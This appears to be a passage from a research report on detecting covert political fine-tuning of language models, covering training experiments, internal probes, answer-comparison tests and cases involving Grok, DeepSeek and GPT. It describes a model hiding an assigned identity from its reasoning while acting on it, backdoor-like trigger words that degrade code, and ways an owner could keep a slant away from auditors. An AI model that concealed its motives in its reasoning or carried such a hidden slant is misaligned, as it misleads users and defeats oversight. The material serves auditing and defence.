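The regulation model needed no trigger string and would have expressed its scepticism to anyone who raised the right laws, but the agent with only chat found it just once in 16 attempts. That agent had no reason to ask about AI laws, and the successful tools provided one. An auditor commissioned to look for political behaviour already has some idea of what to ask about, so these audits probably underestimate how often a specialist would find a strong slant on a recognisable topic.

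These audits probably overestimate how often anyone would find a weak preference. In most of the successful audits, the agent recognised the behaviour by reading a few answers once it had found the right subject or user. If the model only slants its wording, the auditor also has to count answers and compare them with a reference. Neither AuditBench nor Lamerton and Roger's study tested auditors on that task. The preference for Russia comes closest to doing so, but a failure to find it could mean that the agent never raised the subject, missed the preference in the answers, or had little to find because the preference hardly appeared.

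A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could rerun the AuditBench audits on the four Russia models and on Llama without the fine-tuning, telling the agent only that the model may favour some country. In half of the runs, they would also give the agent a few hundred foreign-policy questions with the countries' names swapped. If agents succeeded only with the questions, the problem would be knowing what to ask. If they failed even with the questions, or flagged Llama as often as the Russia models, they would need better measurement and a comparison model before their verdicts could be trusted.

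## Experiments that shift a model's politics by fine-tuning

AuditBench trained its models on examples or descriptions of the behaviour it wanted. A model's owner could change its politics less directly, because fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers about others. In some experiments, the training examples contained nothing that a content filter would flag. Which detection methods could find the change depends largely on how far it spreads.

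### Slant that spreads between topics

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write roughly 1,000 questions on each of six topics, including race, immigration and science. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, neither of which named a party or ideology. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one topic and one side at a time, after removing questions that touched on the other five topics.

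The researchers scored each model by its share of right-leaning answers minus its share of left-leaning ones, so scores run from −1 to 1. Training on a single topic usually moved the scores on the others too. For example, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. A hundred examples about gender and sexuality were enough to move Llama-2's answers about race and the economy in either direction, though its answers about immigration barely moved right until the researchers used more examples. The model shifted substantially even when they mixed 1,000 slanted examples into 52,000 general-purpose ones.

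An ordinary user would probably notice less political leaning than the test measured. The test prompt required the model to take a clear position reflecting a left, right or neutral leaning, so a slight preference could become a fully partisan answer. This amplification could help an auditor, provided that the original model answers the same prompt for comparison.

### Training examples that look harmless

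Chen and colleagues used training answers that took sides on openly political questions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on milder material, in sets of only 50 to 200 examples.

The three main datasets contain answers to the same 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose. When the question is what determines the best tax base, the right-coded answer favours taxing consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-coded answer favours taxing capital income and wealth, because they are concentrated among the rich. The balanced answer weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. Economists could defend any of the three, and the data passes moderation filters.

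Other sets are further from politics. In one pair, either a country fan or someone who prefers hip-hop, pop and indie answers 100 questions about musical taste. The researchers also wrote sets that resemble commercial training data, including 62 practical questions about business and finance and 50 about human resources. The human-resources answers tend to treat individual complaints as signs of a systemic problem.

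### How far the shift spreads

Graham and colleagues call the effect ideological generalisation and measure it in two ways. The first measure, breadth, is the range of subjects outside the training data on which the model's politics changed. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gives each answer a score s from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p in subject area k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model),

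where the bar means an average over repeated answers. A subject area counts towards breadth if its average shift differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

The right-coded economics set moved answers to the right in all ten political and cultural areas, by 0.13 for cultural taste up to 0.32 for criminal justice. The left-coded set moved answers to the left in all ten, by 0.15 to 0.23. Answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food also shifted. The model trained on right-coded economics chose starboard (right) over port (left) 58% of the time, up from 47%, but its choices between east and west did not change.

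As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Fine-tuning barely changed the scores, so it wasn't pushing every answer in one direction.

GPT-4.1 judged fine-tuned copies of itself, which could have distorted the scores, but tests without a judge showed the same pattern. On 159 questions with one left-coded and one right-coded option, the left-coded economics model chose the left option 84% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the right-coded model 23%. The researchers also gave the models 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and measured how much more closely the answers resembled Democrats' than Republicans'. This gap was 0.047 for the original model, 0.072 after left-coded training and 0.008 after right-coded training.

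The shift also varied by subject. The left-coded and right-coded economics models were 0.24 apart on a 2020 survey about guns, but almost identical on surveys about race and trust in science. An auditor who tested only one or two subjects could easily miss the difference.

The effect was smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. The right-coded economics set moved it by 0.04 and the left-coded set by 0.09.

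### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Examples in a prompt can also steer a model, without changing any weights. Graham and colleagues' second measure, amplification, is how much further fine-tuning moves the model than prompting does:

amplification = Δₖ(fine-tuned) − Δₖ(prompted).

For the prompted version, they gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from the training set and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of examples.

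On new economics questions, putting examples in the prompt produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. Right-coded examples moved the model 0.21 to the right, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning. Outside economics, averaged over the ten areas, left-coded examples in the prompt moved the model by 0.15, compared with 0.21 for fine-tuning. Right-coded examples moved it by only about 0.01, although fine-tuning on the same material moved it by 0.21.

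The researchers recommend prompting as a quick way to preview what fine-tuning will do. An auditor who has the training data and the original model could do this in minutes. The preview would have worked well for the left-coded economics set but would have been misleading for the right-coded set, where the prompted model moved slightly left on criminal justice while the fine-tuned one moved sharply right.

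### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models also expressed extreme views. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts about far-right views and 85 about far-left ones, and had a judge score the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Many of these prompts push the model towards an extreme answer, so the researchers also asked each of eight open questions 20 times. These included what the model thinks about immigrants and about women in leadership.

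| Model | Score on far-right prompts | Score on far-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Economics, right-coded | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Economics, left-coded | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Music, right-coded | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Music, left-coded | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Human resources | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |

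The balanced economics model scored as high as the right-coded one on the far-right prompts, so a raised score there doesn't show that the training data was slanted. But when the researchers repeated the test with more answers per prompt, the right-coded model scored 0.40 and the balanced one 0.29, compared with 0.14 for the original model.

The open questions separated them much more clearly. If an auditor asked each of the eight questions once, the right-coded economics model would give at least one extreme answer about 95% of the time, and the left-coded one about 5% of the time. Most of the questions concern ethnic groups, immigration, gender or sexuality, which tend to bring out extreme right-wing views. An auditor looking for a left-coded shift would need different questions. For instance, when asked about landlords, the left-coded music model described those who live off inherited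 property as parasites.

### What an inspection would miss

A buyer who tested only these models' abilities would not notice the political shift. The original GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and every politically shifted model scored within one percentage point of that.

Checking the training data might not help either, depending on what the inspector looks for. A filter for hateful or dangerous text would not flag the right-coded economics set, but a reader who compared viewpoints would notice within a few pages that every answer came from the same school of economics. The music set is harder to detect, because the reader would have to guess that a preference for country music could affect answers about criminal justice.

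Political slant is even harder to spot when the slanted examples are diluted with other data. In Chen and colleagues' mixture, a random sample of 100 examples would include about two slanted ones, too few to reveal an imbalance. An auditor would need to read about 300 to expect six. If all six leaned the same way, that would be fairly good evidence of a slant, since a balanced data set would produce this result only about 3% of the time.

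The breadth of the shift makes up for much of this if the auditor has the original model. A shift of 0.2 is four times the size of the Harbour tilt, so by the earlier formula the auditor needs at most about 100 answers from each model instead of 1,570. The auditor also doesn't need to know which subject the owner trained the model on, because questions about prisons or schools could reveal tuning on economics. Without the original, breadth is less useful, because clean models also lean in the same direction on many subjects.

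An owner could also reduce the spread by mixing in ordinary assistant data. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of it to the economics sets, the average shift from the left-coded set halved, to 0.10, but remained detectable in all ten areas. The shift from the right-coded set fell to 0.02 and remained detectable in only two areas. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1's existing left lean made the right-coded shift easier to dilute.

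This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that 2% slanted data was enough. But they used 1,000 slanted examples instead of 200, the examples were openly political, and the test prompt asked for a position. The newer experiment is probably the better guide to how a recent model would answer ordinary questions. Neither experiment tested a mixture designed to produce a tilt as small as Harbour's.

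### Shifts that nobody intended

The balanced economics set also moved GPT-4.1 to the right in all ten areas, although the set was meant to be even-handed. The average shift was 0.05, about a quarter of the effect of the right-coded set. Rewriting the same answers in the tone of a chat assistant reduced the shift to about 0.01, so the academic style may have caused much of it.

In Gemma, the balanced set appeared to move the model further right than the right-coded set, by 0.06 against 0.04. On the forced-choice test, the right-coded set produced the larger shift, 0.18 against 0.07. When results differ this much between measures, an auditor can't tell from the size of a shift how partisan the training data was.

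The human-resources set is a more realistic example of how a model's politics could shift by accident. Its 50 examples moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15, nearly as far as the left-coded economics set did. A company could train a model on such answers because it liked the advice, without considering how the model would then discuss the environment. Chen and colleagues' general-purpose data also moved Llama-2 to the left, before they added any slanted examples. They suspect that the data contained some political content.

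Training can also change a model's political answers without giving it a recognisable lean. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams. Terry trained one version on 99 teams from the American South and another on 98 from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. The two versions gave similar answers on most of nine political questions, and both differed from the original model. Both expressed more support for the right to bear arms, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one.

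Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually declined to do, or may just have become less coherent. One model, asked to explain a top rating for abortion rights, produced a sentence about anxiety and tacos. A test for any change in the distribution of answers, like the one in *Don't Change My View*, could flag both models. An auditor would also have to check the direction of the change.

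Terry's design also shows the value of a second fine-tuned model. The Southern and coastal versions shifted politically in much the same way. Comparing only the Southern version with the original would have suggested that Southern teams caused the shift. If an owner says that a shift was a side effect of training on local news, an auditor could tune the original model on similar news from elsewhere and see whether the same shift appears. If it does, the owner's explanation becomes more plausible.

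A model's political answers can also shift without fine-tuning. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models written descriptions of a person to imitate, and added explicit political labels in some tests. Right-wing authoritarian labels moved every model in the intended direction. Left-wing libertarian labels moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economics. An outsider with only chat access may therefore be unable to tell whether an owner changed the weights or added a hidden instruction. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that changes in wording, language and answer format also shift political scores, so both models in a comparison need identical tests.

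### Political directions and neurons inside models

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for political leaning in the activations of attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words, in three open models. They found that political perspectives lie along directions in the activations, with similar perspectives closer together. Pushing the activations along these directions made the models' text more liberal or more conservative, as measured on a scale that political scientists use for members of Congress.

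For each attention head, *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* subtracted the average activations for conservative texts from those for liberal ones, the same kind of subtraction used in Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe. The paper tested steering on only one of its seven models, Llama 3.1 8B, and in five of its 14 languages. Directions built from English text also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, although the model gave many more unusable answers in some of those languages.

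Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of the spread between topics. Starting from each of four open models, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics. They then ran the same text through both versions and scored each neuron i by how much its activation a differed:

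Sᵢ = √( average over tokens of (aᵢ(right) − aᵢ(left))² ).

The researchers selected the neurons with the highest scores for each topic. About 4.35% of all neurons were on the list for all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Another 0.65% or so were specific to a topic. The 5% total depends on the cut-off the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how much of a model is political. The large overlap between topics is more informative.

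To test whether the general and topic-specific neurons affect the answers, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into the untuned model as it wrote. Copying activations from the general neurons moved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the right across the topics. Copying them from neurons specific to one topic mainly changed answers about that topic.

Zhang and colleagues report that freezing the general neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by about 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B, this seems to mean about 20 points on their error scale. Relative to its original value, the error fell by about a third. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce the spread. So the general neurons account for some of it, but most of it remained when they were frozen. An owner could use this technique to keep a slant within one topic, where an auditor would have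 fewer chances to notice it.

### Whether these findings can detect tuning

These studies use political directions and neurons to explain or steer models, but none tests whether the same signals can distinguish covertly tuned models from clean ones. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) comes closest, using a partisan direction to compare a model before and after known training.

Tam found the direction by training a probe on 190,491 tweets from members of Congress, using activations from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935. Tam then ran 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics or history, through the chat version and its base model. Scores, with positive numbers on the Republican side, ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model but only from −0.01 to 0.39 in the chat version.

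The chat version's average score was 0.17, about twice the average for Republican tweets, yet its answers were balanced. An auditor who trusted the probe would have reported a Republican lean that users couldn't see in the answers. The score may be high because the start of a sentence is a different kind of text from a finished tweet. Tam also warns against interpreting the raw model's scores as partisan, because the probe learned the direction from the chat version and training may have changed what the direction represents.

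An auditor with the suspect's weights and the original could still measure

average over prompts of v · (h(suspect, x) − h(original, x)),

where v is the partisan direction and h stands for activations, as before. Unlike the sleeper-agent probe, this measurement would pick up a constant shift. As with other comparisons against an original, the auditor would need several ordinary fine-tunes to judge whether the suspect had moved unusually far.

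Even an unusually large shift would show only that the suspect represents these prompts differently along that direction. The model may have been trained on more partisan text and become better at recognising it. To test whether the shift contributes to the slant, the auditor could reverse Zhang and colleagues' copying experiment by putting the original model's activations into the suspect and checking whether its slant shrinks. If it did, the activations they replaced would be part of the cause. The test couldn't show whether the owner had intended the slant, since training on the balanced economics set might produce the same result.

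A small shift wouldn't rule out covert political fine-tuning either. Training can change a model's answers in ways that the chosen direction doesn't capture, as happened with the backdoor that switched a model from English to French. The direction may also represent the wrong political divide. Most of this research uses American liberals and conservatives, though Nourji (2026) has begun to look for similar directions for the European Parliament. If Harbour is a centrist party, a model could favour it strongly without moving left or right.

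The auditor could build a direction from articles that praise and criticise Harbour, but would first need to test it on models deliberately tuned for and against the party. By that stage, counting favourable answers from the suspect and original models would usually be simpler, and it would measure what voters read. The internal methods would be more useful afterwards, for finding out how the training had produced a shift already found in the answers.

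## Political leanings observed in released models

Outsiders who study a commercial chatbot can rarely look inside it, so they score and compare its answers. Different scoring methods can rank the same models in very different orders. A chatbot's answers depend on its weights, on the system prompt (instructions that the operator adds to every conversation), and often on web pages that the model looks up. Covert political fine-tuning changes only the weights, but the system prompt or web pages may produce the same slant in the answers users see.

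### Three ways to score a lean

The most familiar method is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", and the model picks an answer between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". The test's website uses an unpublished formula to turn the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. A questionnaire is easy to run and indicates which way a model leans, but few people ask a chatbot to fill one in, and models often answer differently when they can write freely.

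A second method is to give models writing tasks. IssueBench (Röttger et al., 2025) combines 212 political issues with about 3,900 templates taken from real requests, such as one for a blog post. Another language model then judges which side, if any, each text takes. The tasks are much closer to ordinary use, but this check can miss a text that takes no side and still leaves out an awkward fact.

The third method uses paired prompts, which make the same request about two opposing subjects. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* pairs Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, and asks the model to argue for and against each. A judge model compares the two answers, checking for 38 slanting techniques, and rates the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias. Averaging these ratings gives a percentage score for consistency of tone. A second percentage measures how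 helpful the answers are, because a model could keep its tone perfectly even by hedging everything.

A low score on either percentage doesn't show which side a model favours. The judge also scores helpfulness one answer at a time, so a model that refuses half of all requests could get the same mark whether it refuses both sides equally or refuses only one side.

Vetto, a firm that publishes its own benchmark, instead scores neutrality over a conversation of 26 to 30 messages between the model and a simulated user. Four judge models check the conversation against a list of criteria. The two tests have at least three models in common.

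| Model | Consistency of tone across paired prompts | Vetto neutrality score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 34% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 72% |

The order is reversed. Grok's move from last to first is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between 34% and 30% could easily be chance because Vetto used only 54 scenarios. A model may hold its position under pressure in a long conversation and still describe Obama and Reagan in different tones, so anyone who commissions a single test should ask what kind of neutrality it measures.

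Versions of the same product can also differ widely, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next. Grok 4.1 Fast had the most consistent tone of the commercial models in the paired-prompt test, at 47.4%, nearly twice the score of Grok 4.3.

### Moving the Political Compass without politics

An experiment in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows how often auditors would be misled if they gave the test to a suspect model and its original and treated a significant difference as a sign of political tuning.

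The researchers took four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model separately on eight data sets, one with strongly political text and one without for each of four tasks (classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation). They gave every version the test with ten wordings of the instructions and eight combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its words. That would have made 2,880 tests, but some tuned models couldn't answer every question, which left 2,693.

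Fine-tuning and the wording of the instructions often affected the scores, but the sampling settings hardly did. The researchers then compared each fine-tuned model with its original on both scores, giving 32 comparisons for each kind of data.

| Model | Neutral data: significant shifts | Political data: significant shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Llama 3 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Falcon | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
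| Mistral | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |

The tuned models' scores did shift, but it would be a false alarm to infer that somebody had trained them on politics. If one fine-tune in 100 were political and an auditor flagged every significant shift, about 1% of the flagged models would be political, which is no better than picking models at random.

It is unclear why neutral text moves the scores. Training on summaries or classification may change how readily a model chooses "agree", which can move it across the Compass without changing how it discusses politics. Terry's sports-team models may have shifted for a similar reason. Kamal and colleagues found the same pattern with another questionnaire, 8 Values, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to the Compass.

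The counts leave out the size and direction of each shift, which might separate the two kinds of data better. In one comparison, neutral classification data barely changed Gemma's social score, while political data changed it far more than chance would. The eight word-picking settings also gave nearly the same results as each other, so the 2,693 tests provided less independent information than their number suggests. The political data sets contained text about politics that was not chosen to favour one side. An owner's partisan data could well produce larger and more uniform shifts, as the one-sided economics answers did in Graham and colleagues' experiments.

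The experiment shows that a difference from the original model is not enough to conclude that a model was politically tuned. The auditor also needs to compare the suspect model with ordinary fine-tunes, as when comparing weights or activations.

### Detecting a change in the answers

An auditor can check whether a chatbot's answers to political questions have changed at all, without scoring their political leaning. Kröger and Barkett do this in *Don't Change My View*, using a test that Levin and colleagues had designed to detect whether someone had copied a company's system prompt. The test needs only chat access.

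The auditor writes a few open questions on a sensitive subject and collects k answers to each. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again and collects another k answers to each. A separate program turns every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. If μ₁ is the average embedding of the first batch and μ₂ that of the second, their similarity is

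s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖),

which is 1 when the two averages point in exactly the same direction.

A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so s will fall a little below 1 even if nothing has changed. To find out how far it falls by chance, the auditor pools the old and new answers to each question, deals them at random into two new batches, and calculates the similarity again. After many repeats,

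p = (number of shuffles with similarity no higher than s) / (number of shuffles).

A p below 0.05 counts as a change. Because the shuffling happens within each question, differences between questions can't cause an alarm.

Kröger and Barkett tested this by changing the system prompts of four commercial models. In one set of tests, they gave the model a religious belief. In another, they made it believe a conspiracy theory and told it never to say so. In the last, they rewrote xAI's long published system prompt for Grok 4 to favour a conservative Christian outlook. Each set had only five questions.

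| Change to the system prompt | Models tested | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | 3 | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Conspiracy theory | 3 | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Edited Grok 4 prompt | 1 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

These results are excellent, but the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because all 37 detections concern one hand-written edit. The false alarm rate also comes from pairs with identical system prompts. Operators often revise their prompts, and Levin and colleagues found that even a typo in one can produce a detectable change. The test would flag a new instruction to write shorter answers just as it would flag a political one.

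All the experiments changed the models' instructions, not their weights. In principle, an auditor could use the same test to compare a suspect model with its original. But the test is so sensitive that it would probably flag nearly every fine-tune, political or not, much as the Compass comparison does. The experiments also tested only wholesale changes in outlook, so they don't show how small a tilt the test could detect.

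The test needs a batch of answers from before the change, so it is most useful as a low-effort first check on a product whose answers somebody has been recording. If it detects a change, an auditor could look more closely, using paired prompts or a count of favourable answers to establish the direction of the change.

### Political influence that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might hope to find a political motive there. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to answer Political Compass statements as a Democrat, a Republican, or a radical version of either. In half the tests, they also told it never to mention this identity and to make its reasoning appear neutral.

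The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model agreed with the statements. It also shows how often the reasoning cited the assigned identity when that identity had changed the answer.

| Assigned identity | Change in agreement, open | Identity cited, open | Change in agreement, hidden | Identity cited, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +6.5 | 67% | +14.5 | 0% |
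| Radical Democrat | +11.3 | 89% | +12.9 | 0% |
| Republican | +19.4 | 18% | +23.4 | 0% |
| Radical Republican | +32.3 | 48% | +38.7 | 0% |

The instruction to hide the identity removed every mention of it, but the effect on the answers was at least as large as it was without the instruction. With the identity hidden, three of the four effects were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the radical Democrat effect narrowly missed significance.

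Agreement is a crude measure because some of the statements are left-wing and others right-wing. The model agreed more often when given either party's identity, so the figures show that the identity affected its answers but not in which political direction. The identity also came from an instruction, whereas a model that its owner had fine-tuned towards Harbour would have no instruction to conceal. That model might leave the party out of its reasoning because training had never taught it to describe its own lean. Neutral-sounding reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model is neutral, whether the lean would come from an instruction or from fine-tuning.

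Changing the input reveals bias better than reading the model's reasoning. In their main experiments, Arcuschin and colleagues made two versions of a loan, job or university application that differed in one detail, and compared the model's decisions. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. When religion changed the decision, the reasoning cited it only 12.4% of the time. The 3.7-point effect is smaller than the Harbour tilt, but the researchers found it in a closed commercial model using only chat.

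The researchers also tested the method on biases they had planted by giving Gemma 3 secret instructions about loan decisions. It detected 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction right each time. An auditor could use the same design to test whether a model treats a job applicant who has volunteered for Harbour differently from one who has volunteered for a rival. Like other comparisons within one model, this is suited to finding a slant that appears under specific conditions, but not one spread across the model's answers.

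### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's politics is Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and answers users on the social network X. Most of the evidence concerns Grok's system prompt.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, an employee had added the subject to the system prompt without approval, and xAI soon removed it. Users could see that the answers were off topic without a statistical test. xAI never published the altered prompt, so Kröger and Barkett had to write their own for their experiment.

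The changes that summer were more deliberate. In June, Grok generated a response stating that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to be "politically incorrect". Grok then produced text praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction for a time. On 11 July, a new prompt included an instruction not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

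The New York Times tested the effect of these prompts by putting the old versions back into Grok through its API and asking 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Random variation would also move some answers to the right, so the count alone is only moderately convincing evidence of the prompts' effect. Individual answers make the link clearer. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say with the May prompt but named the left with the July prompt.

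When the reporters changed Grok's instructions, its answers changed too, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the shift. This doesn't show whether xAI was also changing the weights over those months. However, a version of Grok for businesses, which lacked the political instructions, answered about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini, which suggests the weights contributed little at the time.

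The case was also only partly covert. Musk complained about Grok's answers in public, and xAI had begun to publish its main prompts. By 2026, the company was advertising the slant. A spokesperson quoted in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". Outsiders still can't see how much of the slant the company now builds in by training.

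### Weights, searches and hidden text in the 2026 midterms

A test before the November 2026 midterm elections shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a model's weights from other influences on its answers. Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and required them to name one candidate. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

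Parikh used the API. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question, though Parikh says simple rewording avoided the refusals and produced much the same recommendations.

Both models searched the web before answering. GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, and Grok more often for their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. When Parikh turned off web search and repeated the test on 30 races, GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times.

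Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, whereas Grok's comes from its searches. The claim about GPT is well supported, because its preference barely changed without web access. But models that nobody has tuned for politics often lean left too, so finding the preference in the weights doesn't show that OpenAI put it there on purpose.

The conclusion about Grok is less secure. If a model declines 27 times out of 30, its responses provide almost no evidence of its preferences. Fine-tuning could also train a model to search for crime rather than healthcare, and that slant would vanish if search were disabled. Instructions could have the same effect. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok's API included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. To separate the explanations,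 they would need to run the same weights without the hidden text and give both models the same web pages.

A source's effect on a model can differ between countries. In a study of Japanese elections described by Stanford APARC, Hall and Miyazaki found that letting a model search X pushed its voting recommendations further left, the opposite of what American experience would suggest. One model had also treated the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper as ordinary news media. That mistake could affect the model's advice even if nobody had altered its weights.

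OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any detectable political bias. A model could meet that figure and still choose Democrats 97% of the time when pressed to name a candidate, because ordinary users rarely demand one. It could also have a political tilt that is spread across many answers and doesn't show in any single one.

Comparing a model with other companies' models doesn't show what is normal either. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that models lean centre-left across the industry. If so, a model tuned slightly leftward would look typical, and one tuned from the left back to the centre would stand out.

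### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

A company can censor a chatbot with an app filter that deletes answers after the model writes them, or by training the model to avoid certain subjects. The Chinese company DeepSeek does both. Anyone can download its models, so researchers can test them without the company's app. Downloaded copies of its R1 model still evade subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 or give the Chinese government's position on them.

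In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that details irrelevant to a programming task, such as the customer's location, could affect how secure R1's code was. Without such details, 19% of the programs had security flaws, compared with about 27% when the researchers told R1 that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. They ran the weights themselves, so a filter in DeepSeek's app couldn't have caused the difference.

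This resembles a backdoor, with a politically sensitive word as the trigger and worse code as the payload, although the effect is far weaker than in most planted backdoors. An auditor who knows the word can test for the effect without the original model. By the earlier sample-size formula, about 400 programs written with the word and 400 without it would be enough to detect a rise from 19% to 27%.

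CrowdStrike suggested that the poor code was a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's content rules, which might have taught it to associate certain words with something negative. Testing this explanation would require the training data or a version of the model from before that training. CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone.

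A general test of American politics would have missed this. The prompts in the paired-prompt test cover subjects such as gun control and Reagan, but not Tibet. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model, scored 33.2% on that test for consistency of tone, between Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

### Models tuned for Russian and Ukrainian users

Some developers adapt an open model to a particular language and publish the result, so an outsider can compare it with the original. *Friend or Foe?* compares Google's Gemma 3 with three models adapted from it. Saiga is for Russian speakers, and Lapa and MamayLM are for Ukrainian speakers. A Bulgarian institute built MamayLM.

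The researchers chose ten disputes about the war, such as whether Ukrainians are a separate nation and whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime". They asked each model, in English, Ukrainian and Russian, to divide 100% between the well-documented position and the Russian government's. Each prompt had two versions, one asking for a careful weighing of arguments and one phrased as a casual question.

The table gives the average support for the documented position when the prompt was in Russian and asked for careful analysis.

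| Model | Intended users | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian speakers | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian speakers | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | General | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian speakers | 50.5% |

The political slants of Saiga and Lapa were the reverse of what their intended users would suggest. On the "Nazi regime" question, Saiga gave the documented position 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Both listed similar facts, but Saiga described the Russian arguments as propaganda, while Lapa presented them as a legitimate school of history.

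Asking who would benefit is still a sensible way for auditors to choose which subjects to test, but this finding suggests they should look for shifts in both directions.

The evidence about Lapa is stronger than the evidence about Saiga. Lapa's average is about 20 points below Gemma's, and its lead over the Russian position disappears almost entirely. Saiga's average is only eight points above Gemma's, and each average rests on ten questions. Gemma's answer on national identity was 35% with the analytical prompt and 75% with the casual one, a difference that would move a ten-question average by four points. The researchers asked everything five times, but this couldn't reduce the uncertainty because they had switched off the randomness in the models' word choice and got the same numbers every time.

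The comparison also does not show what caused the shifts. The researchers suggest that Saiga's training data included Russian-language journalism rebutting the government's claims, and that Lapa's contained little political argument in Russian. They inferred this from the models' answers without inspecting the data. Nobody has shown that any of the three developers intended a political effect.

### Whether backdoor detectors played a part

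None of these leanings was found with a backdoor detector. Users noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa, reporters replayed its old prompts, and researchers compared answers from the other models. Outsiders couldn't have used a scanner that needs the weights on Grok or GPT.

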